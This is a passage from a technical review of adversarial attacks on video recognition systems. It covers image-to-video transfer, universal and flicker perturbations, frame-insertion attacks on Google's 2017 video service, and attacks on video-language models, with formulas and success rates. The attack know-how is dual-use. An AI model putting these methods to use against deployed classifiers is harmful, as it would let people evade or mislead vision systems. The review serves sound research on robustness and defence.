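The targets were two sizes each of SlowFast, a non-local network and a temporal pyramid network (TPN), which combines features at several speeds. All six use 3D convolution and none is recurrent. The test had one clip per class, and all six networks had labelled every clip correctly. The table gives the fooling rates, averaged over the six targets. Dispersion reduction, an earlier attack with the same ε, makes features more uniform instead of turning them away from their original direction:

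| Image network | I2V, UCF101 | Dispersion reduction, UCF101 | I2V, Kinetics-400 | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 20.8% | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 20.3% | 75.0% | 41.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 14.2% | 54.3% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 17.3% | 55.3% | 27.5% |
| All four together | 65.7% | – | 77.9% | – |

ResNet-101 was by far the best single source of perturbations, and all six target video models were built on 3D versions of ResNet. Wei and colleagues trained the targets from scratch on video, so the attack didn't rely on copied weights. Networks with similar designs apparently learn similar features even from different data.

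They also report that the features of the image networks and of a video network moved away from their original directions together during the attack, with correlations close to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that fall steadily over 60 steps will correlate strongly.

### One perturbation for every video

I2V has to run separately on each clip. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, computed a universal perturbation from 10,000 still ImageNet photographs. It has 32 frames, δ₁ to δ₃₂, and the attacker repeats it to cover longer clips. For a photograph x and perturbation frame n, the attack minimises

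Σₖ cos( F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ) ) + Σⱼ cos( F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ) )

F gives the image network's features. The first sum turns the photograph's features away from their original direction. It uses four copies of the photograph, each with random noise ηₖ added, so that the perturbation doesn't fit individual pictures too closely. The second sum treats copies of the photograph with neighbouring perturbations (j = −2, −1, 1 and 2) as a short video and makes their features less similar, because neighbouring frames of real video usually have very similar features.

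The perturbation achieved average success rates of 79.31% on Kinetics-400 and 51.96% on UCF101, with ResNet-101 as the source and an ε of 16. A universal version of I2V reached 65.90% and 30.48%. The target models came from the same three families as before, so none was recurrent.

Kim and colleagues don't mention excluding clips that the networks already mislabelled. The networks mislabelled 28.6% of the clean Kinetics-400 clips and 9.6% of the clean UCF101 clips. If the success rates include those clips, the perturbation accounts for roughly 51 percentage points on Kinetics-400 and 42 on UCF101, and most of the difference between the datasets disappears.

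The perturbation worked about equally well when Kim and colleagues shifted its start by up to eight frames. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which frame the classifier starts from.

It is uncertain whether pushing neighbouring frames apart would help against a classifier that averages features. If the features of all 32 frames change by the same amount in the same direction, the average changes by that full amount, but if they change in 32 directions at right angles to one another, it changes by only 1/√32, or 18%, as much. Such jumps between frames might disrupt an LSTM more because they also disturb its gates, but that needs testing.

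### Attacks through a shared encoder

Developers often build a video system by training a smaller network for their own task on top of a large public encoder. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems using only the encoder, without knowing the task, the training data or the added network. A CNN+LSTM with a frozen public CNN has the same structure, but the paper reports no results for a recurrent target.

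Their main task was temporal action detection, which means finding each action in a long video along with its start and end. The attacker computed perturbations on VideoMAE, an open video encoder, by increasing the sum of three losses. The first measures how far the features have moved. The second, a contrastive loss, compares frames with one another, and increasing it makes an attacked frame's features match those of other clean frames better than those of its own original. The third is the temporal-consistency loss:

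L_TC = 1/(T − 1) Σₜ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)]

Here zₜ is the feature vector of attacked frame t. The loss is 0 if neighbouring frames' features all point the same way and 1 if each is at right angles to the next, so increasing it turns neighbouring features away from each other.

The table gives detection scores on the THUMOS14 dataset (mean average precision, for which higher is better). All the attacks used an ε of 8. The plain attack increases only the first loss. BSR is an earlier method that computes its gradients on copies of the input with shuffled and rotated blocks:

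| Detector | Encoder weights | Clean | BSR | Plain attack | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40% | 46.11% | 6.73% | 0.12% |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.85% | 46.99% | 6.77% | 0.44% |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.85% | 50.30% | 7.02% | 0.29% |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17% | 52.50% | 19.18% | 4.07% |

The three detectors with frozen encoders stopped working almost completely. AdaTAD kept little of its accuracy, even though its builders had adjusted the encoder's weights for the task. Combining the new losses with a different base attack reduced AdaTAD's score further, to 3.05%.

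Most of the improvement over the plain attack comes from the contrastive loss, and the temporal-consistency loss contributes very little. The plain attack left an average score of 9.93%. Adding only the temporal loss reduced this to 9.07%, while adding only the contrastive loss reduced it to 1.42%. Adding both reduced it to 1.23%. The 0.19-point difference between using both losses and using the contrastive loss alone is smaller than the 0.30-point variation that Lu and colleagues found between repeated runs on part of the dataset. These results are therefore weak evidence that breaking up the sequence of frames helps an attack.

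Lu and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that answers questions about video, through SigLIP, an encoder trained on still images and text. The attack overturned an average of 61.39% of correct answers on three tasks. A standard attack on the same encoder overturned 59.05%, so access to the encoder mattered far more than the new loss functions.

### Three reasons why a perturbation may transfer

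A perturbation made on one model can work on another because the two share weights, because they learned similar features separately, or because the perturbation simply makes the picture worse. Builders could avoid sharing weights by training their own encoder, but that wouldn't help with the other two causes. The last isn't really an adversarial effect, since ordinary noise or heavy compression could do the same damage.

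An attacker can use a perturbation mirrored left to right as a control. It keeps the same pixel changes and the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns, but they no longer line up with the picture. Suppose the attacker tests two video models whose encoders share a design. One uses the attacker's own encoder, and the other uses an encoder with separately trained weights. If the mirrored perturbation fools the separately trained model on 10% of clips and the original fools it on 40%, loss of image quality explains about 10 points and shared features another 30. If the original fools the model with the attacker's encoder on 90%, shared weights add about 50 more.

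Existing experiments cover parts of this design. I2V succeeded against networks trained from scratch on video, so shared weights aren't necessary. Dispersion reduction had much lower fooling rates under the same pixel limit, which suggests that loss of quality can't explain most of I2V's success. But dispersion reduction also attacks features, so its rates don't measure the effect of quality loss alone.

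BSR is a rough control for shared encoders. It barely harmed the detectors on THUMOS14, so a perturbation within the ε limit isn't enough by itself to break them. The two perturbations may still have differed in size, because the attack took four steps of 2 units each, and a pixel whose gradient changed sign between steps would have moved by less than 8 units. BSR also did more damage on the Charades dataset, where it reduced the average score from 31.50% to 24.96%.

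The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned encoders suggests that identical weights help the attacker, but AdaTAD differs from the other detectors in ways other than its encoder. A better test would fine-tune the encoder of one detector by different amounts and apply the same perturbations each time. The high transfer rates between recurrent networks in the sparse-attack experiments need a similar check, because those networks may have shared a CNN.

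### Where transfer is weak

I2V's success depends heavily on the source image network. I2V fooled the larger TPN on only 21.78% of UCF101 clips when the source was VGG-16, compared with 61.38% when it was ResNet-101. Perturbations computed on a video model can also transfer poorly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a universal perturbation computed on the larger SlowFast network fooled that network on 98.93% of UCF101 clips but the larger TPN on only 8.62%.

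Image perturbations also transfer less well to models that answer questions in words. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied I2V to four video language models, using CLIP's image encoder as the source. On the MSVD-QA dataset, I2V overturned an average of 35.80% of correct answers, but this figure overstates the damage because it doesn't count answers that changed from wrong to right. A weaker attack in the same study overturned 20.74% of one model's correct answers, yet that model's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 53.81% to 54.08%. I2V reduced the four models' average overall accuracy from 56.0% to 47.8%. On a second dataset, the accuracy of one model, VideoChat, barely changed (38.92% before and 38.59% after).

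Transfer improved when Huang and colleagues used BLIP-2, a model that handles both images and text, and also attacked the part that connects the two. Average accuracy on MSVD-QA then fell to 26.8%. Some of this improvement could come from shared weights if any of the targets reuse parts of BLIP-2.

The attack also depends on altering the frames that the target reads. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for 30% of the frames. The attack overturned 32.65% of correct answers when they left the other frames clean, and 57.98% when they copied each perturbation to the frames after it, up to the next frame with its own perturbation.

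V-BAD needed an average of 84,294 queries to make the CNN+LSTM for UCF101 give a chosen wrong label, more than 100 times as many as when any wrong label would do. It still failed on 6.9% of clips.

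## Attacks on deployed and real-time video systems

In the experiments so far, the attacker usually knew which frames the classifier would process. A deployed system takes its frames from a longer video or a live stream, and its software selects the frames and sets where each clip begins. An attacker can exploit this process, but must first work out how it operates.

### A still image in Google's video service

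In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service in April 2017. The service labelled the content of a video and divided the video into shots. The researchers could see only the service's output, so they didn't know whether the network behind it was recurrent.

They submitted the same video several times and got identical results, which suggested that the service didn't pick frames at random. They then made a one-minute video from a single picture of a building and replaced one frame in every second with a picture of a car:

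| Frame replaced in each second | Labels returned |
|---|---|
| None | Only building-related, such as "classical architecture" |
| First | Only car-related, such as "Audi" and "sedan" |
| Second, or any later frame | Only building-related |

The service evidently based its labels on only the first frame of every second. The pattern was the same for videos of other lengths, frame rates and compression formats.

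Hosseini and colleagues then inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into three of Google's sample videos, at the start of every second. In all 12 combinations, the top label matched the inserted picture, with a confidence of 95% to 99%. At 25 frames per second, the picture took up only 4% of the video.

The inserted picture filled every frame that the service read, so the attack was not the small perturbation that the 4% figure suggests. A person who saw only those frames would also have answered "car". The network may therefore have labelled its input correctly, and the mistake was to use one predictable frame to represent each second of video. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, leaves the true content visible in the frames that the model reads.

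Sampling alone doesn't explain some other results. The attack still worked with one picture inserted every two seconds, when half of the sampled frames showed the original video. It also worked when the altered frames were a blend of 75% original and 25% inserted picture. Setting a random 5% of the pixel values in each sampled frame to 0 or 255 was enough to produce irrelevant labels. A later step must also have failed, but outside tests can't show whether it was the network that describes single frames or the step that combines its outputs.

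Ordinary adversarial examples did not fool the service. Hosseini and colleagues expected video compression to remove much of the adversarial noise. They also had no access to the service's weights, so the perturbations may not have transferred.

Hosseini and colleagues proposed sampling one random frame from each second as a defence. If an attacker inserts a picture once per second, each sampled frame has a 4% chance of being that picture. In a one-minute video, the 60 sampled frames would include the picture at least once about 91% of the time, but only 2.4 times on average. They simulated a stronger attack by replacing two random frames per second, which puts the picture in about five of the 60 sampled frames. The labels stayed mostly the same, and none described the picture. A single inserted frame would therefore probably not have been enough to fool this service on a video of that length.

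Google has changed the service since then. API Evangelist (2019) reposted a release note announcing that users could choose between a "stable" and a "latest" model for labels. The newest entry in Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes* dates from November 2021. It is unclear whether Google changed the sampling, so the attack results are established only for the 2017 version of the service. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, support ended on 14 September 2026 and the service will shut down a year later. Google recommends its Gemini models as a replacement.

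### When the attacker doesn't know where a clip starts

A classifier for live video usually processes a sliding window, a fixed number of consecutive frames that moves forward in regular steps. An attacker with full access to the model knows the window's length and step size, but not the frame at which the system started.

Li, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much a frame's perturbation depends on its position in the input window. They used C3D, which has no recurrence and reads 16 frames at a time, and computed perturbations for each of the 16 possible starting points. When the same frame was fifth in one window and ninth in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that they had the same pattern. If each window starts before the previous one ends, a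 frame appears in several windows at different positions, so a perturbation made for one position can't suit them all.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a universal perturbation p of 16 frames that the attacker repeats without a break. It has to work in every rotation, whichever of its frames comes first in the window. It should also affect only one chosen action, because a system that mislabelled everything would soon attract attention. Training minimises

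Σₒ { λ Σ_{x∈T} −log[1 − Q(x + Roll(p, o))] + Σ_{x∈S} −log Q(x + Roll(p, o)) }

Here Q is the softmax value of a clip's true label, T is the set of clips that show the chosen action, S is the set of all other clips, and Roll(p, o) rotates the perturbation by o frames. The first part falls as the chosen action becomes harder to recognise, and the second falls as the other clips keep their correct labels. The weight λ balances the two. No pixel value could change by more than 10, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale.

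The table gives the share of clips of the chosen action that C3D mislabelled, averaged over all 16 starting points. Jester is a collection of hand gestures:

| Chosen action | Perturbation trained for one start | Perturbation trained for every start |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | 68.26% | 84.00% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.78% | 79.03% |

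The perturbation trained for one start reached 84.49% on UCF101 when the attacker guessed the start correctly, so training a perturbation to work for every start barely reduced its effectiveness.

The attack also affected other actions. C3D correctly labelled 96.1% of clean UCF101 clips, but only 87.52% of the clips of other actions under attack. For the "sliding hand right" attack on Jester, the figures were 90.03% and 81.03%. For "shaking hand", Li and colleagues give 57.78% both as the success rate of the older attack and as the share of other gestures that kept their correct labels under the new one. One of these may be a copying error. If the second figure is right, the new attack disrupted many of the other gestures too.

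An even simpler perturbation adds the same pattern to every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to time it to the video. On UCF101 it worked about as well as the perturbation that changes from frame to frame. C3D evidently recognises many of these actions from their appearance, so the attacker has little need to disrupt the order of events. The fixed pattern was weaker on the gesture "shaking hand", succeeding on 70.92% of clips. No other gesture in the collection has similar movements, and Li and colleagues suggest that an attack on it has to change over time.

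A one-frame attack can instead handle an unknown window start by altering enough frames that every possible window has an altered frame at a position where I3D or SlowFast is weak. Both methods assume that the attacker can digitally alter the video between the camera and the classifier. Li and colleagues had full access to C3D's weights and added their perturbations to recorded clips, so they tested the constraints of live video but not a deployed system.

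### Flicker from a lamp

An attacker who can't alter the video file may still be able to alter the light in the room. Pony, Naeh and Mannor attacked video networks by applying a uniform colour shift to each frame (*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, 2021). The networks they targeted, I3D, R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D, are all convolutional and have no recurrence.

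Each frame needs only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. For I3D, which read 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker controls 270 numbers instead of about 13.5 million. The search for a perturbation δ over T frames adds two penalties to the usual term for fooling the classifier:

(β₁/3T) ‖δ‖² + (β₂/3T) ( ‖∂δ/∂t‖² + ‖∂²δ/∂t²‖² )

The first penalty keeps the colour shifts small. The second discourages sharp spikes and sudden changes between frames, which make flicker easier to notice.

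Pony and colleagues fooled I3D on every clip when they computed a separate flicker for each one, with an average shift of about 2.5 units on the 0 to 255 scale. A universal flicker fooled I3D on 93.0% of new clips but needed an average shift of about 40 units. A universal flicker that works from any starting frame fooled it on 83.1%, with an average shift of about 46 units. The tests left out clips that I3D mislabelled even without a flicker.

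Shifts of this size could do damage even without a computed pattern, so Pony and colleagues also tried random flicker. The table compares their universal flicker with the most successful of three random kinds:

| Largest shift allowed | I3D, computed | I3D, random | R3D, computed | R3D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 units | 26.2% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 16.4% |
| 26 units | 58.4% | 23.6% | 70.4% | 36.7% |
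| 38 units | 78.1% | 34.2% | 83.4% | 48.6% |
| 51 units | 93.0% | 48.0% | 90.3% | 57.6% |

The computed pattern matters, but random flicker alone fooled I3D on nearly half of the clips at the largest shift. Much of the weakness is therefore ordinary sensitivity to unsteady lighting. Google's service had a similar weakness in 2017, when Hosseini and colleagues found that brightening a single frame by 10 units made it report a new shot.

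Pony and colleagues then played the patterns through a colour LED bulb while a camera filmed a person in the room. They ran the bulb at about half brightness so that it could both brighten and dim, and corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's. They used smoother patterns because the bulb couldn't change instantly. In one trial, I3D correctly labelled the action "ironing" before the flicker began and later switched to "drawing". The switch was delayed while the classifier's 90-frame window filled with altered frames, which takes 3.6 seconds at 25 frames per second. The correct label returned after the flicker stopped.

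For that trial, they computed the flicker from a clean recording of the scene. They also demonstrated a universal flicker that needs no such recording, but people in the room can see it.

These trials show that the misclassification can also occur with a real lamp and a real camera. Pony and colleagues present them as example videos without a success rate, so how often the attack works is unknown. They also don't report a control trial with random flicker. Given the results in the table, that control is necessary to tell whether the computed pattern caused the wrong label or any strong flicker would have.

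### Models that read a few frames and answer in words

In a video-language model, a visual encoder turns each frame it processes into tokens, the units that a language model takes as input. The language model then uses these tokens to answer the user's question. Most such models process only a few evenly spaced frames, often 8, 16 or 32, however long the video is. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) found that these models often fail to report content that appears only briefly.

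Gemini, which replaced Google's older service, samples one frame per second by default. Hosseini and colleagues inferred the same rate for the older service, but this doesn't establish that their attack would work on Gemini. On 1 September 2026, Google introduced an alternative in which the model searches the video and selects which moments to inspect (tbreak, 2026). This makes it harder for an attacker to predict which frames the model will use, but it doesn't protect those frames from manipulation.

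Sparse sampling makes a one-frame attack much harder for someone who doesn't know the sampling rule. A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. If the model reads 16 of them, a randomly chosen frame has a 0.4% chance of being included. An attacker who knows the rule can alter one of the 16, but the other 15 are still clean.

The effect of altering every frame that the model reads is less clear. Tang, Dai and colleagues (*VIDDoS*, 2026) took two attacks designed to make image models write needlessly long answers and applied them to all the sampled frames of a video. They tested LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen3-VL and Video-LLaVA on three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the average answer length changed by less than seven tokens.

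The exception was Qwen3-VL on a set of general questions, where one attack appeared to lengthen the answers from 29 to 87 tokens, but random noise had the same effect. The results also list the attack as 0.09 seconds faster than the clean run, although the times given for the two are 3.56 and 1.22 seconds. The clean figures probably come from a different set of runs.

Tang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to how these models combine frames, which they believe dilutes a perturbation on any single frame. That would make sense if most frames were clean, but these attacks altered every frame the model read. In that case, averaging would weaken the perturbations only if they pushed the features of different frames in different directions.

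Many of these models don't average over time. In the typical design that Cao and colleagues describe, the encoder processes each frame separately, reduces the number of tokens within it and then joins the tokens from all the frames into one sequence. That reduction could remove fine noise, but it would do the same to a still image. Some models do pool over time, so the explanation may hold for them.

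Another test by Tang and colleagues is evidence against dilution. They optimised a small additive pattern directly for Qwen3-VL, apparently using the same pattern in every frame, and the answers still averaged 2.0 tokens. Averaging identical patterns doesn't weaken them. The limit on the size of the change, or the model's strong tendency to answer "yes" or "no" in this test, may explain the result better.

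An answer's length is also weak evidence of whether it is correct, since an attack could change "yes" to "no" without adding a token. The transfer tests by Huang and colleagues showed that frame-by-frame perturbations can change such models' answers, even if they don't make the answers longer.

Researchers could test dilution directly by altering one frame and adding more and more clean frames around it. They would also need to repeat the test with every frame altered. If dilution is the right explanation, the effect on the answer should shrink as clean frames are added in the first test, and shrink much less in the second.

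## Confident labels for meaningless images and sequences

The attacks described so far start with a real clip and make the model mislabel it. An attacker can also start with noise and search for a meaningless picture or clip that still gets a confident label. This is easy with still images. It is also mathematically possible with recurrent video classifiers, but a brief search found no study that had tried it directly.

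### How to make a fooling image

The main method in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* is an evolutionary search that needs only the network's softmax outputs. The search keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these pictures, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the stored picture for any class in which it scores higher.

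Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune stored the pictures in two ways. One stores every pixel value separately, and the results look like television static. The other stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical and repeating patterns. They ran the search on LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

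| Network | Type of picture | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static was much less effective on AlexNet, but it still produced at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Gradient ascent was more reliable. The researchers started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and used gradients to raise one softmax output step by step until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

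A confidence threshold would not filter out the evolved patterns. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so a threshold at that level would reject half of those photographs and still accept more than half of the patterns.

The patterns often contain a fragment of the object the network names. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange on blue. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence a little, so extra copies of a feature count as extra evidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects.

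Many fooling images are specific to one network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for 64.4% of the evolved images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. Even when the outputs of three networks with different designs were averaged, the search reached 90% confidence for 231 classes.

### Retraining with a "fooling" class

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make LeNet resistant to fooling images by adding a class for them and retraining the network repeatedly, each time adding pictures that had fooled the previous version. The median confidence score for new fooling images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

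The remedy worked much better on AlexNet. Training it with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class lowered median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The added class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one, and the training did not prevent fooling without that imbalance.

But the retrained network had largely learned to recognise how the pictures were made. The researchers gave it 70 pictures from a website where people use the same kind of small network to breed recognisable images. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although people could tell what they showed. The researchers also measured the low confidence after retraining by repeating the same evolutionary search, so it is little evidence of whether the network resists gradient attacks.

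### What the softmax leaves out

A softmax divides a total probability of one among a fixed set of classes, with no share for "none of these". A classifier for 101 actions can indicate low confidence only by spreading that probability, down to about 1% for each action. This happens when the logits are close together, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them together for inputs unlike the training data.

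If one class leads each of the other 100 by g, its softmax value is

1 / (1 + 100e⁻ᵍ)

A logit lead of 9.2 over every other class gives 99% confidence, and a lead of 13.8 gives 99.99%. Confidence depends only on this lead, so if a clip gives "archery" a logit of 0 and every other action a logit of −14, the classifier reports archery with over 99.99% confidence. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, recommends maximising a class's logit instead of its softmax value when the aim is to see what the class responds to, because an optimiser can raise the softmax value by suppressing the other classes.

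Nguyen and colleagues suggested a related explanation for fooling images. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real pictures occupy. The classifier can assign high confidence to a strange picture deep inside that region. The researchers thought a generative model might resist fooling better because it also estimates how likely the picture itself is. Later evidence weakened that hope. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites studies in which generative models rated unfamiliar images as highly likely.

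### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that many image networks inevitably assign high confidence to some strange inputs. Their theorem covers networks built from the usual convolution and pooling layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.

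Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between classes k and j is

f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. Unless two classes tie for the lead, the leading class's gap over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax value approaches 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that V has no two identical rows in any region. Hein and colleagues consider that condition very weak.

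Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then moved the scaled values back into the valid range. The four networks with ordinary training were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures.

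### Why an LSTM is different, and how little that helps

The theorem needs logits that can grow without limit, and an LSTM's hidden state can't supply them. Each hidden unit is an output gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The gap between the logits of classes a and b is

z_a − z_b = Σᵢ (w_{a,i} − w_{b,i}) hᵢ + (b_a − b_b)

and its size can't exceed Σᵢ |w_{a,i} − w_{b,i}| + |b_a − b_b|, however extreme the frames are.

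Scaling up a whole clip makes the CNN's features grow, which typically pushes each gate towards 0 or 1 and each candidate value towards −1 or 1. The hidden state then settles at fixed values and the confidence stops changing, possibly at a high level but not necessarily near 1.

The limit does little to prevent overconfidence, though. Take a classifier with 256 hidden units and 101 classes, the sizes used for LRCN on UCF101. Assume that the biases are equal and that the leading class's weight on each unit differs from every other class's by the same amount:

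| Weight difference per unit | Largest logit gap | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.56 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 5.12 | 63% |
| 0.03 | 7.68 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | Within a billionth of 1 |

If the difference is 0.1, the bound is 256 × 0.1 = 25.6, and 100e⁻²⁵·⁶ is about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bounded state therefore guarantees modest confidence only if the weights are very small.

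These figures are upper bounds that a real clip may never reach. Reaching them would require every hidden unit to be close to its limit and to have the sign that favours the leading class over all 100 others. But 99% confidence requires a lead of only 9.2, or 36% of the largest gap in the last row, so many units could be weak, or even favour other classes, without lowering the confidence much.

An attacker can also push the hidden state closer to its extremes by repeating a meaningless frame than by showing it once. After one frame, each entry of the memory cell lies between −1 and 1, so no hidden unit can exceed tanh(1), or 0.76, in size. After two frames, the limit is tanh(2), or 0.96.

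LRCN's readout averages over frames, so it labels a whole clip confidently only if the softmax value for that label is high in most frames. The 2/T limit for averaging without recurrence applies to a single altered frame, so it doesn't restrict a clip made entirely of meaningless frames.

### The nearest experiments on video

The experiment on a CNN+LSTM classifier that comes closest to a fooling test is in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), though it had a different purpose. The paper describes a way to create pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit, and applies it to LRCN's 101 action outputs to produce a synthetic 160-frame video for each action. The researchers judged these videos "qualitatively sensible", so they weren't meaningless in the way fooling images are. The method uses an image generator that steers the search towards natural-looking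 pictures, which is the opposite of what a fooling test needs.

The synthetic frames did not follow one another smoothly, and LRCN's classification barely depended on their order. Shuffling the frames of a real video didn't substantially change its classification either. A set of frames that each make the same label more likely might therefore be enough to fool LRCN, even without convincing movement.

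*What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018) also creates inputs that excite chosen units in video networks. Its objective includes penalties that keep the result smooth and within a natural range. A direct test would be to drop those penalties, start from random noise, and use gradient ascent to raise the softmax output of a CNN+LSTM. The researchers would need to report the confidence reached for every action and compare it with that for plain noise and real clips. They would also need to show the sequences to people, since an optimised sequence might resemble the action.

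### Recognising unknown actions

A separate line of work asks whether a video classifier can reject actions it never learned, a task called open-set recognition. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, replaced the softmax with a measure of how much evidence the network has found. Their method, DEAR, gives each of K classes a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ and computes

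αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

where pₖ is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. With 101 classes and no evidence at all, S is 101, every class gets about 1%, and u is 1. If one class then gains 909 units of evidence, its probability rises to 90% and u falls to 0.1. Adding the same amount of evidence to every class also lowers u, whereas a softmax ignores equal additions to the logits.

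DEAR also adds a calibration term to training, which penalises the network for being certain when it is wrong or uncertain when it is right. It also has a module that discourages the network from relying on scenery, by pushing its features away from those that a network can learn from shuffled or separate frames.

Bao and colleagues trained four networks on UCF101 and used HMDB51 and MiT-v2, a larger collection with 305 classes, as sources of unknown actions. The table gives the probability that a random unknown clip looks less familiar to the system than a random known one. Guessing would give 50%:

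| Network | Softmax, HMDB51 | DEAR, HMDB51 | Softmax, MiT-v2 | DEAR, MiT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 75.68% | 77.08% | 79.94% | 81.54% |
| TSM | 77.99% | 78.65% | 82.38% | 83.92% |
| SlowFast | 79.16% | 82.94% | 82.88% | 86.99% |
| TPN | 77.97% | 79.23% | 81.35% | 81.80% |

DEAR was better in all eight comparisons, but by an average of only 1.9 points. Bao and colleagues emphasise its larger gains over other methods for estimating uncertainty, such as running the network several times with random units switched off, but those methods did worse than the plain softmax here. A softmax can be badly overconfident and still rank known clips above unknown ones fairly well. No score could be expected to reach 100%, because a few of the "unknown" actions also appear in UCF101 and the researchers left them in.

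The background often caused the mistakes. DEAR most often confused "shoot ball" from HMDB51 with archery, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the large areas of grass in both.

Later papers address harder versions of the task. *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (2023) extends the evidence approach to scenes with several people or several simultaneous actions. *Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) tries to tell unknown actions apart as well as reject them, using the positions of joints and objects instead of raw frames. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), a system learns each action from a few examples and must accept or reject every new clip.

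In all of these tests, the unknown clips show real actions from classes the system hasn't learned. A system that rejects such clips may still accept crafted noise. An attacker with access to DEAR could search for frames that raise the evidence for one class, which would also lower the reported uncertainty. The four networks in DEAR's main comparison weren't recurrent, so the results don't cover LSTMs either.

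Experiments on still images show that a network can learn to give low confidence to noise without becoming less confident about photographs of unfamiliar classes. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including noise optimised to raise their confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on optimised noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% that an even split among ten classes would give, and accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, average confidence was 76.4% with or without this training.

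### Whether people can guess the machine's label

If people see nothing in a fooling image, they should do no better than chance at guessing its label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight online experiments, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. They asked most participants to "think like a machine" and choose the label a network had given. The images stayed on screen until people answered, so the experiments didn't test brief viewing.

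They reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed:

| Task | People analysed | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
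| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to choose from | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
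| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

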